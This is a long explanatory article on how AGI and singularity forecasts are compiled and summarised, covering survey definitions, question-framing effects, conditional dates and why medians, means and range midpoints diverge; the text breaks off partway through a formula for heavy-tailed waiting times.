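# How to summarise AGI and singularity forecasts that span decades, and why midpoints and means mislead

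## What is being averaged when people report an average AGI date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify and about when one will arrive, with dates ranging from the end of 2026 to well after 2100. Journalists and analysts tend to summarise these forecasts as a single figure, such as a mean, a median or the halfway point of a range. They do the same with forecasts of a technological singularity, a hypothesised point at which AI-driven change becomes extremely fast. Whether the figure means anything depends first on what went into it, and then on how it was calculated.

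AIMultiple, a technology research firm, has kept a running page of AGI and singularity predictions since mid-2017. The May 2025 edition, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, covered 8,590 predictions, a number the press repeated. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, working from an edition of 18 February, reported that "an averaging of the data" gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2061. BB.lv's *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025), relaying the Daily Mail, said that scientists had combined the forecasts of 8,590 scientists and entrepreneurs to determine when the singularity will occur. ZME Science gave a 50% chance by 2040.

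### What AIMultiple counted

The 8,590 is the sum of the participants Dilmegani lists: 5,288 people who answered surveys of AI researchers, 3,290 participants in four questions on Metaculus (a public forecasting website), and 12 prominent individuals. So more than a third of the "scientists and entrepreneurs" were members of a website that anyone can join, and a member who answered two of the four questions was counted twice. The list of surveys also includes one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that did not ask its 475 respondents for an AGI date.

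The range from 2040 to 2061 has a much narrower base, because it draws only on surveys and leaves out the Metaculus participants and the 12 individuals. Dilmegani writes that "most surveys" indicate a 50% probability of AGI between those years, and doesn't mention averaging. This most naturally means that each survey gives a year by which AGI is as likely as not, and that most of those years fall inside the range. One survey on the list, in which half the respondents expected machines to do 99% of paid tasks before 2068, falls outside it. An average of the surveys would have been a single year, but Live Science reported a span of 21 years.

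The wording can also mislead. A 50% probability of AGI "between 2040 and 2061" sounds like an even chance that it arrives inside that window, but a survey with a 50% date of 2050 may have much of its probability before 2040 or after 2061. Dilmegani's sentence invites this misreading. Live Science went further with the largest survey and reported a 50% date as a deadline, saying that AGI would arrive by 2040 "at the latest".

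The 2040 date was itself doubtful. It came from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and two other sources give that survey's 50% date as 2047. One is *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The other is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked and revised. The February 2026 edition of Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, from AIMultiple, raised the total to 9,800 predictions and kept both the 2040 date and the old range. By November 2026, a further edition had raised the total to 10,000, changed the survey's 50% date to 2047, and changed the range to 2047 to 2061. Dilmegani does not explain the change, but it looks as though correcting one entry moved the lower end of a range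 that was supposed to summarise thousands of opinions.

AIMultiple does average predictions in one place, the graph at the top of the page. According to both 2026 editions, Dilmegani takes a weighted average of the predictions made in each year within each category (individuals, scientific surveys, prediction markets and the like). A weighted average multiplies each date by a weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. Neither edition discloses the weights, which can change the result. For example, two of the Metaculus questions date from 2022. In one, 172 participants expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, in 2029. In the other, 81 participants expected the first AGI, as judged by top forecasters, in 2035. Equal weights give an average of 2032, while weighting by the number of participants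 gives about 2031. The difference is small because the two dates are close, and it would be larger if they were further apart.

### The events behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Dilmegani requires a system to match human cognitive abilities across all tasks, which is a higher bar if "all" is taken literally. AI Impacts avoids the term and asks about two other milestones in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), whose rounds include 2022 and 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern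 what is feasible, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment. Respondents place the two milestones decades apart, though one might expect them to fall close together.

The singularity, by contrast, is a claim about the pace of change. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* recounts that in 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within three decades, and that the human era would end shortly after. In one version of the idea, AI systems take over the research that improves them, and their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so speed would grow without limit in a finite time unless physical limits prevented it. The name comes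 from mathematics, where such a point is called a singularity.

AGI might lead to a singularity quickly, slowly or never, but Dilmegani treats the two terms as names for the same event. In the May 2025 edition, Dilmegani's list of individual predictions gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date as 2045, with a 2024 revision to 2032. Further down, a summary of a talk by Kurzweil gives 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil therefore has three different dates, and the one that enters an average depends on which event the compiler had in mind.

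### What a forecast consists of

A single year is the simplest forecast and the hardest to interpret, because "AGI by 2030" may mean the forecaster's best guess, the year by which AGI is more likely than not, or a date by which the forecaster is nearly sure. Some single years are barely forecasts. AIMultiple has long listed Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, at 2040. In 2021 a reader pointed out in the comments that Winston had been joking that people had promised human-level intelligence in 20 years for half a century, and that he would say 20 years too if someone held a knife to his throat. Dilmegani reworded the entry, which still gives 2040, and conceded that the firm should have read the source more carefully.

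A quantile is more informative. It is the year by which a forecaster gives the event a stated probability, so the 50% date is the median. A forecaster who gives the probability of arrival by each year has given a full cumulative distribution, a curve that never falls over time. If T is the year in which AGI arrives, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and the quantile for probability p is the year t at which F(t) reaches p. The curve may never reach 100%, because a forecaster may assign some probability to AGI never arriving.

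Dilmegani reports that in January 2026 eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competitive record, together gave a 10% probability of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. These are three points on one probability curve. Quoting only 2041 leaves out the 10% chance the group gave to AGI arriving within the year, and the 10% chance it gave to AGI arriving after 2164 or never.

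Prediction markets often work the other way, fixing the year and letting the probability vary. According to Dilmegani, traders on Kalshi in August 2026 put a 45% chance on OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030. That is one point on a probability curve, not a median date that can be averaged. To get a median, the analyst has to guess the shape of the rest of the curve.

It is also easy to confuse a probability with a share of people. The 2024 edition of AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* reported that 10% of participants in Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 survey of researchers thought AGI likely by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Later editions present the 50% and 90% figures as probabilities that AGI will have arrived, which is a different claim. If every respondent gave AGI a 50% probability by 2040, they would all agree that it was as likely as not to arrive by then.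 If half were certain of AGI by 2040 and half were certain of a later date, they would disagree about the date even though none of them was unsure.

### Where forecasts come from

Surveys put the same questions to many people at one time. They can reach researchers who have no stake in a particular company, and well-designed ones collect several quantiles from each respondent. The public usually sees a condensed version. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents gave a 25% chance of HLMI in the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Anyone who averages 2047 with dates from other surveys is averaging summaries that leave out the spread of opinion within each survey.

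Forecasting platforms and panels collect forecasts on the same questions repeatedly. Metaculus lets participants revise their forecasts at any time and publishes a running aggregate, which in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours describes this aggregate inconsistently, as a mean in a graph caption and a median in the text. Panels choose their members and survey them in waves. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 205 experts, 52 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 601 members of the public between April and May 2026. Dilmegani reports that, assuming AGI arrives at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance of its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the probability for each of those years would be lower.

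Individual statements come from interviews, blog posts and conference talks, and they make most of the headlines. The speakers may have first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems, but they may also be raising money. Few state a probability, and those who do don't do so every time. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI roughly a 50% chance by 2030. In October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected it within two to three years, which Dilmegani records as 2028–2029. The second forecast is surely shorter, but it is hard to say by how much because he gave no percentage. Other statements have to be converted into a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 of "a few thousand days", which Dilmegani recorded as 2035.

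Models derive a date from assumptions. Those that Sarma and colleagues call compute-centric extrapolate trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity that developers use to train AI systems. The modeller must also assume how much computation AGI would take, and uncertainty about that figure spreads the forecast over many years. A model can produce a full cumulative distribution, conditional on its assumptions, and critics can change one assumption to see how the date changes, which they can't do with an interview. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used the growth of training computation to estimate a 50% chance of human-like AI by 2040. Dilmegani lists this estimate under individual predictions, next to Elon Musk's expectation of an AI smarter than any human by 2026.

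### Seven forecasts and three summaries

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to see. Suppose that in 2026 seven forecasters name these years for AGI:

2027, 2029, 2031, 2035, 2042, 2060, 2100

Suppose the forecasters all have the same event in mind and each year is the forecaster's 50% date, which avoids the confusions above. People commonly summarise such forecasts in three ways.

The range midpoint is the year halfway between the earliest and latest forecasts: (2027 + 2100) ÷ 2 = 2063.5. The calculation does not use the other five forecasts.

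The mean is the sum of the years divided by the number of forecasts, which is 14,324 ÷ 7 ≈ 2046.3. Averaging the waiting times from 2026 to each forecast date gives the same result. The waits are 1, 3, 5, 9, 16, 34 and 74 years, which add up to 142, and 142 ÷ 7 is about 20.3 years.

The median is the middle forecast in date order. With seven forecasts, that is the fourth, 2035, with three earlier and three later.

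An article could therefore report, with correct arithmetic, that the same seven forecasters expect AGI in 2035, in 2046 or in the second half of 2063. The first and last of these dates are 28.5 years apart. Five of the seven named a year before the mean, and six named a year before the midpoint.

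## Do the dates refer to the same event and the same probability?

The seven invented forecasters were all forecasting the same event, and each gave a 50% date. Published lists of AGI dates rarely meet either condition. A list may mix dates for different milestones, or combine one person's most likely year with another's deadline, and no choice of average can correct for these differences.

### Two milestones, 69 years apart

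The best evidence that the forecast date depends on the event comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which AI Impacts asked researchers about two milestones that sound almost alike, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined 50% date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

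HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation, but both definitions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents also had to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for jury service.

The size of the gap surprised the researchers. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation too. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then FAOL can't come later, and for every year t a consistent forecaster must satisfy

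P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

Such a forecaster would give FAOL the same 50% date as HLMI or an earlier one. The respondents as a group gave FAOL a later date. No individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts asked different random groups about each, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also grows with the probability. The 10% dates are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the survey's original method and got 80% dates of 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL.

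Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference, but they mention two ways the questions differed besides their definitions. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of the hardest cases, while people who only read the words "every task" may have pictured more ordinary ones.

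The other difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Suppose respondents saw a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out automation for good. Their overall chance of automation would then reach 50% only when their chance without disruption reached about 55.6%, because 0.9 × 55.6% ≈ 50%. A straight line between the HLMI dates for 50% (2047) and 80% (2110) reaches 55.6% in about 2059. On those assumptions, the missing instruction would explain only about 12 years of the 69-year gap.

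Grace and colleagues also derived a date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated, assuming that progress wouldn't accelerate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL, but it doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because human-level performance in one area is a lower bar than outperforming people at everything.

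AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The authors still could not explain the gap, though they thought the definitions and the wording might both contribute. The gap was 56 years in this round and more than 60 in each of the three earlier ones, so it is unlikely to be due to who happened to answer.

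Definitions also change as other writers repeat them. Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap, but they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. Under that definition, a large gap would not be puzzling, and a reader who took 2047 from the RAND report would attach it to the wrong event.

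With a looser definition, the date can lie in the past. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The running total of these shares passes one half in the last group, so the middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031 at the latest. The sample is small and differs from the AI Impacts one, and nearly two years of progress separate the surveys, so the earlier date can't be attributed to the definition alone. But averaging 2031 with 2098 because both come from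 "surveys of AI researchers" would combine answers to different questions.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Even when the event is the same, the form of the question changes the answer. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent saw only one form throughout the survey, to limit confusion.

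A forecaster with a settled view should give consistent answers to both forms of the question, because the answers are points on the same cumulative distribution. In one form the forecaster is given a probability and supplies a year, and in the other they are given a year and supply a probability. Adamczewski published the raw answers before any curve fitting, and their medians for 2023 are as follows.

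| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

People who named years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Among people who named probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. The form of the question therefore doubled the median time to a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves to the answers, which gave 17 years for one form and 34 for the other.

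The effect on FAOL is harder to measure. Respondents who named years put the 10% point at 40 years, and those who named probabilities put it at 50 years. The 50% points can't be compared, because the second group was asked about horizons of at most 50 years, and its median answer at 50 years was still 10%.

The effects of the definition and the question's form add up. For 2023, the table puts the chance researchers gave to machines outdoing people at everything within 20 years at 50% if the question is about tasks and respondents name the year, but at 2% if it is about occupations and respondents name the probability. The definition had the larger effect. Moving from tasks to occupations added 50 years to the median wait for a 50% chance, while changing the form added 20.

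The form of the question affects forecasts about familiar jobs as well as milestones that are hard to picture. The median chance of automating the work of retail salespeople by 2043 was 50% among respondents who gave probabilities, but only about 15% of those who gave years put the 50% point at 2043 or later.

People still disagree widely when they answer the same question. Asked how long until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, respondents at the 15th percentile (earlier than about 85% of the others) said 7 years and those at the 85th said 50. For FAOL, the answers were 20 and 200 years.

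AI Impacts knew about the effect and kept both forms on purpose. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, explains in the *FAQ* on its methods that the team asks similar questions in several ways to learn whether seemingly unimportant wording choices affect the answers, and earlier rounds showed that they do. The published 2047 combines both forms, so it falls between two different answers, and the data don't show which is closer to what researchers believe.

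Other sources of forecasts differ in the same way, since prediction markets often fix the year that other questions leave open. When two such sources disagree, some of the disagreement may come from how the questions are framed. That doesn't justify subtracting 17 years from a market's date, because traders with money at stake may be less easily swayed by the framing than survey respondents.

### What a bare year can mean

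A forecaster who names a year without a probability could often have named several other years just as honestly. Suppose that in 2026 someone assigns these probabilities to the year AGI arrives: 6% to 2027, 11% to 2028, 9% to 2029, 8% to 2030, 6% to 2031, 5% each to 2032 and 2033, 2% to each of the next 20 years, and 10% to a later date or never.

The forecaster could truthfully answer "When will we have AGI?" with any of four years. The earliest plausible year is 2027. The most likely single year, the mode, is 2028, but its probability is only 11%. The probability that AGI has arrived reaches 50% in 2033, the median, and 90% in 2053.

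The mode comes before the median here because the probability rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades. Forecasts of AGI often have this shape, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but can always take longer. Suppose ten people hold exactly this view, and five report the mode, 2028, while five report the median, 2033. Someone compiling the forecasts will see a five-year range and an average of 2030.5, and will probably write that experts are divided, although all ten agree.

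*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply, has caused this confusion because the year in its title was a mode, and its authors' medians were later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median AGI date of around 2031 at the time of a tweet it cites. Someone recording a forecast from the title would have entered 2027. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and Lifland's median puts him in the later group.

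At the other end, Live Science presented the forecast as a deadline, "by 2040 at the latest". It gave the wrong year, 2040 instead of 2047, but the more serious error was the wording, which turned an even chance into a near certainty. On the survey's curve, HLMI had less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Even if "at the latest" means a probability of only 80%, the curve doesn't reach that level until 2110.

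Words such as "likely" and "probably" suggest more than 50%, but one speaker may mean 55% and another 90%. In the example above, the 55% date is 2036 and the 90% date is 2053.

### Should the two milestones be merged?

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it is odd to publish dates 69 years apart and leave the reader to choose. Adamczewski argues that analysts should pool the answers and publish a single curve, mostly for the practical reason that one headline figure will always be repeated more than the rest, and people offered two will take the one that suits them. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, he found seven that gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

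The survey keeps tasks and occupations apart, but it merges the answers of people who named years with those of people who named probabilities, even though the wait for HLMI was twice as long under one form of the question as under the other. He also argues that anyone who objects to combining answers that depend on wording should object to that merger as well. Some would rather say that expert opinion is undefined or unstable. He replies that science routinely aggregates things that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that it has to do so to get a useful result.

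Adamczewski's pooled curve gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date reflects both the merger and a change he made at the same time to how respondents' curves are combined. He gives the two milestones equal weight by resampling from the smaller FAOL group. If every answer had counted once, FAOL would have made up about 31% of the pool (774 of 2,488), and the curve would have been closer to HLMI. Neither weighting follows from the definitions. Adamczewski says he is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

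Grace and colleagues separately report forecasts for automating every task and for automating every occupation, which is sensible because nobody knows why the forecasts differ. Respondents may see the two milestones as less closely connected than their definitions imply. Asking in several ways tests how stable the answers are, and merging them into one headline figure hides the differences AI Impacts found.

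The disagreement is ultimately about whether respondents thought both questions described the same event. If they did, the gap is a measurement error, and averaging over wordings is a sensible way to reduce it. If they did not, the merged curve describes no event that anyone forecast, much like an average of dates for AGI and the singularity. Four rounds of the survey can't settle this, because repeating the same two questions reproduces the same gap. It would help to ask the same people both questions, or to ask about all occupations without first showing the list of jobs.

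Until someone does that, the separate dates are safer to use in a wider pool of forecasts. The other forecasts have their own definitions, and a compiler can match HLMI or FAOL to them but can't match a blend. Adamczewski is right about selective quotation, though seven articles are weak evidence of how common it is. A compiler can also avoid it without merging the dates, by running the whole calculation once with each date and printing both results. In a list of seven forecasts, replacing 2047 with 2116 moves the mean by 69 ÷ 7, or almost ten years, so printing both results shows the reader how much depends on the wording of one survey's question.

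### Checks before a date enters a pool

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) is a good list to practise on because it mixes nearly everything described above. According to its title, Stanford researchers believe AGI is only three years away. The table below the title lists forecasts by company heads, surveys and forecasting groups without indicating which can be compared. Before using them, a compiler would have to check the following.

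1. The event, in the forecaster's own words. ABC Money defines AGI as matching or surpassing people across virtually all tasks. It then includes a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others that AI has already reached human level in key cognitive tasks. Some tasks are not virtually all tasks, so this can't go in as a forecast of AGI for 2025.

2. The conditions. A date that assumes undisturbed science, or assumes that AGI arrives at all, will be earlier than the same person's unconditional date.

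3. The probability. For Samotsvety the table gives a 10% date as well as the 50% date of 2041, and only 2041 belongs in a pool of medians. Dario Amodei's "likely by 2026–2027" and Demis Hassabis's "probably 3–5 years away" come with no number. Sam Altman's entry, that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, has no date either.

4. The form of the question, where there was one. A pool that mixes named years with named probabilities should label them, so that a reader can see whether the sources differ along that line.

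5. What the percentage is a percentage of. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected a figure of 23% for a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. Its first report presented the figure as the probability of the scenario. In fact the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the scenario matched reality best, and one can expect that share of votes while giving the scenario a quite different probability.

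6. The original. Secondary accounts changed the year and the certainty of the 2023 survey in one case and the definition of HLMI in another.

Samotsvety's 2041 is the only entry in ABC Money's table that gives a single year with an explicit 50% probability, and even that entry omits the team's definition of AGI. The Metaculus entry, about November 2033, might qualify as a 50% date for a defined event, but someone would first have to look up what the site's question requires and which statistic the date represents. The entry for academic surveys, "50% probability of AGI between 2040–2050", is ambiguous in the same way as AIMultiple's range, described earlier.

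A date that refers to a different event needs a separate pool. If the event matches but the date has a known probability other than 50%, the compiler can still use it as one point on that forecaster's probability curve. If the probability is unknown, the compiler can work out the median implied by each of two readings of the date, enter the range between those medians, and check whether the result changes.

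## Why do midpoints and means of dates mislead?

A pool of dates can pass all of those checks and still give a misleading summary. For the seven invented forecasts of 2027, 2029, 2031, 2035, 2042, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2035, the mean is about 2046 and the midpoint of the range is 2063.5. Most of the difference between these figures comes from the forecast of 2100.

### When one forecaster changes a date

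If the forecaster who named 2100 changes to 2200 and the other forecasts stay the same, the range midpoint moves from 2063.5 to (2027 + 2200) ÷ 2 = 2113.5. The mean moves from about 2046 to 14,424 ÷ 7, or about 2061, and the median stays at 2035.

Changing the latest forecast from 2100 to 2200 moves the midpoint 50 years later and the mean about 14 years later, because that forecast has a weight of one half in the midpoint and one seventh in the mean. The median doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts and 2200 is still later than 2035.

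The midpoint also barely responds to new opinions. If 100 more people join the group and all name 2030, the median becomes 2030 and the mean drops to about 2031, but the midpoint stays at 2063.5. Adding forecasts can widen a range but can't narrow it. They can widen it far more at the late end than the early end, so midpoints tend to get later as a list grows, even if opinion stays the same.

The mean has a milder form of the same problem. A forecast made in 2026 can't put AGI's arrival before 2026, only nine years before the median, but there is no limit on how late it can be. If the three earliest forecasters switched to 2026, the mean would fall by only 1.3 years, and the forecaster at 2100 could cancel that by moving to 2109. A mean later than the median is therefore normal for AGI dates and doesn't show that the typical forecaster expects a long wait.

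The midpoint of a published range also depends on where the range starts and ends. When AIMultiple changed the lower end of its range of survey dates, the midpoint moved from 2050.5 to 2054, although the survey answers had not changed.

### When someone says "never"

If an eighth forecaster says that AGI will never arrive, the range has no latest date and therefore no midpoint. The forecasts no longer have a mean year either, because "never" is not a number. Treating it as an infinite wait makes the mean infinite.

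The median can still be found, because "never" goes last in the order. With eight answers, it falls between the fourth and fifth, which are 2035 and 2042. Analysts conventionally report the halfway point, 2038.5, but any year in that gap would divide the group equally. If more people joined and answered "never", the median would be 2100 once there were six such answers. With a seventh, half the group would be saying "never", and the median would no longer be a definite year.

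The mean can also mislead within a single forecast. The LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that anyone who gives "never" any probability has an expected arrival time that is infinite or undefined, depending on how they model it. Someone with a "two-year timeline" must therefore mean something else. The post suggests the median, or a conditional mean, which averages only the cases where AGI arrives.

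The forecaster in the previous section gave a 10% probability to "after 2053 or never". If all of that 10% falls on 2100, the mean date is 2042. If it falls on 2500, the mean is 2082, and if all of it goes to "never", the mean is undefined. The median is 2033 in all three cases. The mean therefore depends heavily on the distant future, which the forecaster knows least about.

Compilers often leave out answers of "never", which can move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose the forecaster who named 2100 becomes more sceptical and says "never" instead. If the compiler drops that answer, the mean of the remaining six is about 2037, nine years earlier than before, so the group appears to expect AGI sooner because one person became more doubtful about it. The median also moves earlier, to between 2031 and 2035. If the compiler had kept the "never" and placed it last, the median would have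 stayed at 2035.

Some polls have contained enough "never" answers to shift the median. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of the 123 participants who voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said never. Another question asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 chose 50 years or less, 26 chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 19 chose never. The median voter is the 45th, just outside the 50-year group, but if the 19 are excluded, the median of the remaining 70 falls inside that group.

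### Dates that assume AGI arrives

A conditional date is legitimate if it is reported with its condition. The LEAP panel's date of 2050 for AGI is conditional. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered two questions between 20 April and 11 May. Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

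Here AGI meant a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreed AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

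To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

P(agreed AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the panel's even-odds date is later than 2050. Applying the same calculation to the panel's conditional 25% and 75% dates gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. A straight line between the conditional dates for 50% (2050) and 75% (2065) puts that at about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the published median.

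The remaining 20% combines the probabilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives after 2100, and that it arrives earlier but most of the panel declines to recognise it.

These figures are approximate because the product of two group medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreed AGI before 2100 at 40%, 80% and 90%. Assuming it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 10%, 50% and 90%, but we can't tell from the published medians which expert gave which estimate. The product of the two medians, 80% and 50%, is 40%.

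If the experts at 40%, 80% and 90% also gave 10%, 50% and 90% respectively, the individual products are 4%, 40% and 81%, and their median is 40%, as expected. If the first two experts' second answers are swapped, the products are 20%, 8% and 81%, and the median is 20%. Another pairing gives a median of 45%.

People who think AGI is likely this century probably tend to expect it sooner. That would make the experts' answers resemble the first pairing, in which multiplying the medians gives the right result, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median.

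### What very late answers did to two surveys

Müller and Bostrom also ran their own survey of 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence existed. Their definition covered most human professions instead of every task, which is the looser definition that Sarma and colleagues attributed to the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never".

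| Probability | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 28 (16.5%) |

The mean 50% date is 2081, 41 years later than the median. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 153 years. Read as a bell curve, the range of 2081 plus or minus 153 years would start in 1928. The answers are lopsided because, as Müller and Bostrom point out, outliers can only be late.

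The choice of average can even change which group appears to expect the milestone sooner. The median forecast was 2040 among participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, and 2050 among a group of highly cited AI authors. The means reverse that order, at 2073 for the conference participants and 2072 for the highly cited authors.

All these means also cover only the respondents who gave a date, because Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they had recorded each "never" as 5000, the last year on the menu, the mean 50% date would have been about 2201 instead of 2081. For the 90% date, they left out a sixth of the respondents, who were the most sceptical. Recording those answers as 5000 would move that mean from 2183 to about 2647.

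AI Impacts had no menu in its 2023 survey. Respondents typed in a number of years, and some typed much larger numbers than others. Adamczewski lists the raw means beside the medians:

| Wait until | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 41.2 years | 40 years | 508,000 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years | 1,310 years | 70 years | 784,000 years |
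| 90% chance | 50 years | 457,000 years | 100 years | 1,010,000 years |

The mean can be 784,000 years even if nobody forecast a wait of that length, because Grace and colleagues recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. This form of the HLMI question had 875 respondents, so one "never" would add about 114,000 years to the mean. Four would add about 457,000 years, which is almost exactly the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI.

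The FAOL means fit the same explanation. If half of the 774 people who answered about FAOL named years, then two, three and four "nevers" would give means of roughly 517,000, 775,000 and 1,034,000 years, all close to the reported figures. The match doesn't prove that these were the numbers of "nevers", but it suggests that a handful of people and an arbitrary code account for nearly all of each mean. With a code of one billion years, the same answers would have produced means about ten times as large.

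The HLMI mean of 1,310 years needs a different explanation, because even one answer coded as 100,000,000 would have made it much larger. At least one respondent must have entered a very large number. A single answer of one million years would add 1,143 years to the mean.

Some respondents gave very large numbers by mistake, typing a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues corrected this by subtracting 2023 from answers between 2000 and 3000. Without the correction, one person typing 2043 instead of 20 would have added 2.3 years to the mean wait for HLMI. The rule could also introduce errors, since it would turn a sincere forecast of 2,500 years into 477.

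None of this undermines the survey's published dates of 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues report that their results were insensitive to the 100,000,000-year code, because they averaged probability curves instead of the raw years. Someone who expects an almost endless wait contributes a probability near zero for this century, and zero is the lowest any answer can contribute.

### Why a larger survey may not help

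A larger sample normally reduces the effect of one odd answer on the mean, because each of a thousand answers has a weight of only a thousandth. But if larger samples also bring in more extreme answers, the mean may never stabilise.

Let T be the waiting time, and suppose that beyond some shortest wait t₀ the probability of waiting longer than t years is

P(T > t) = (t₀ / t)^a

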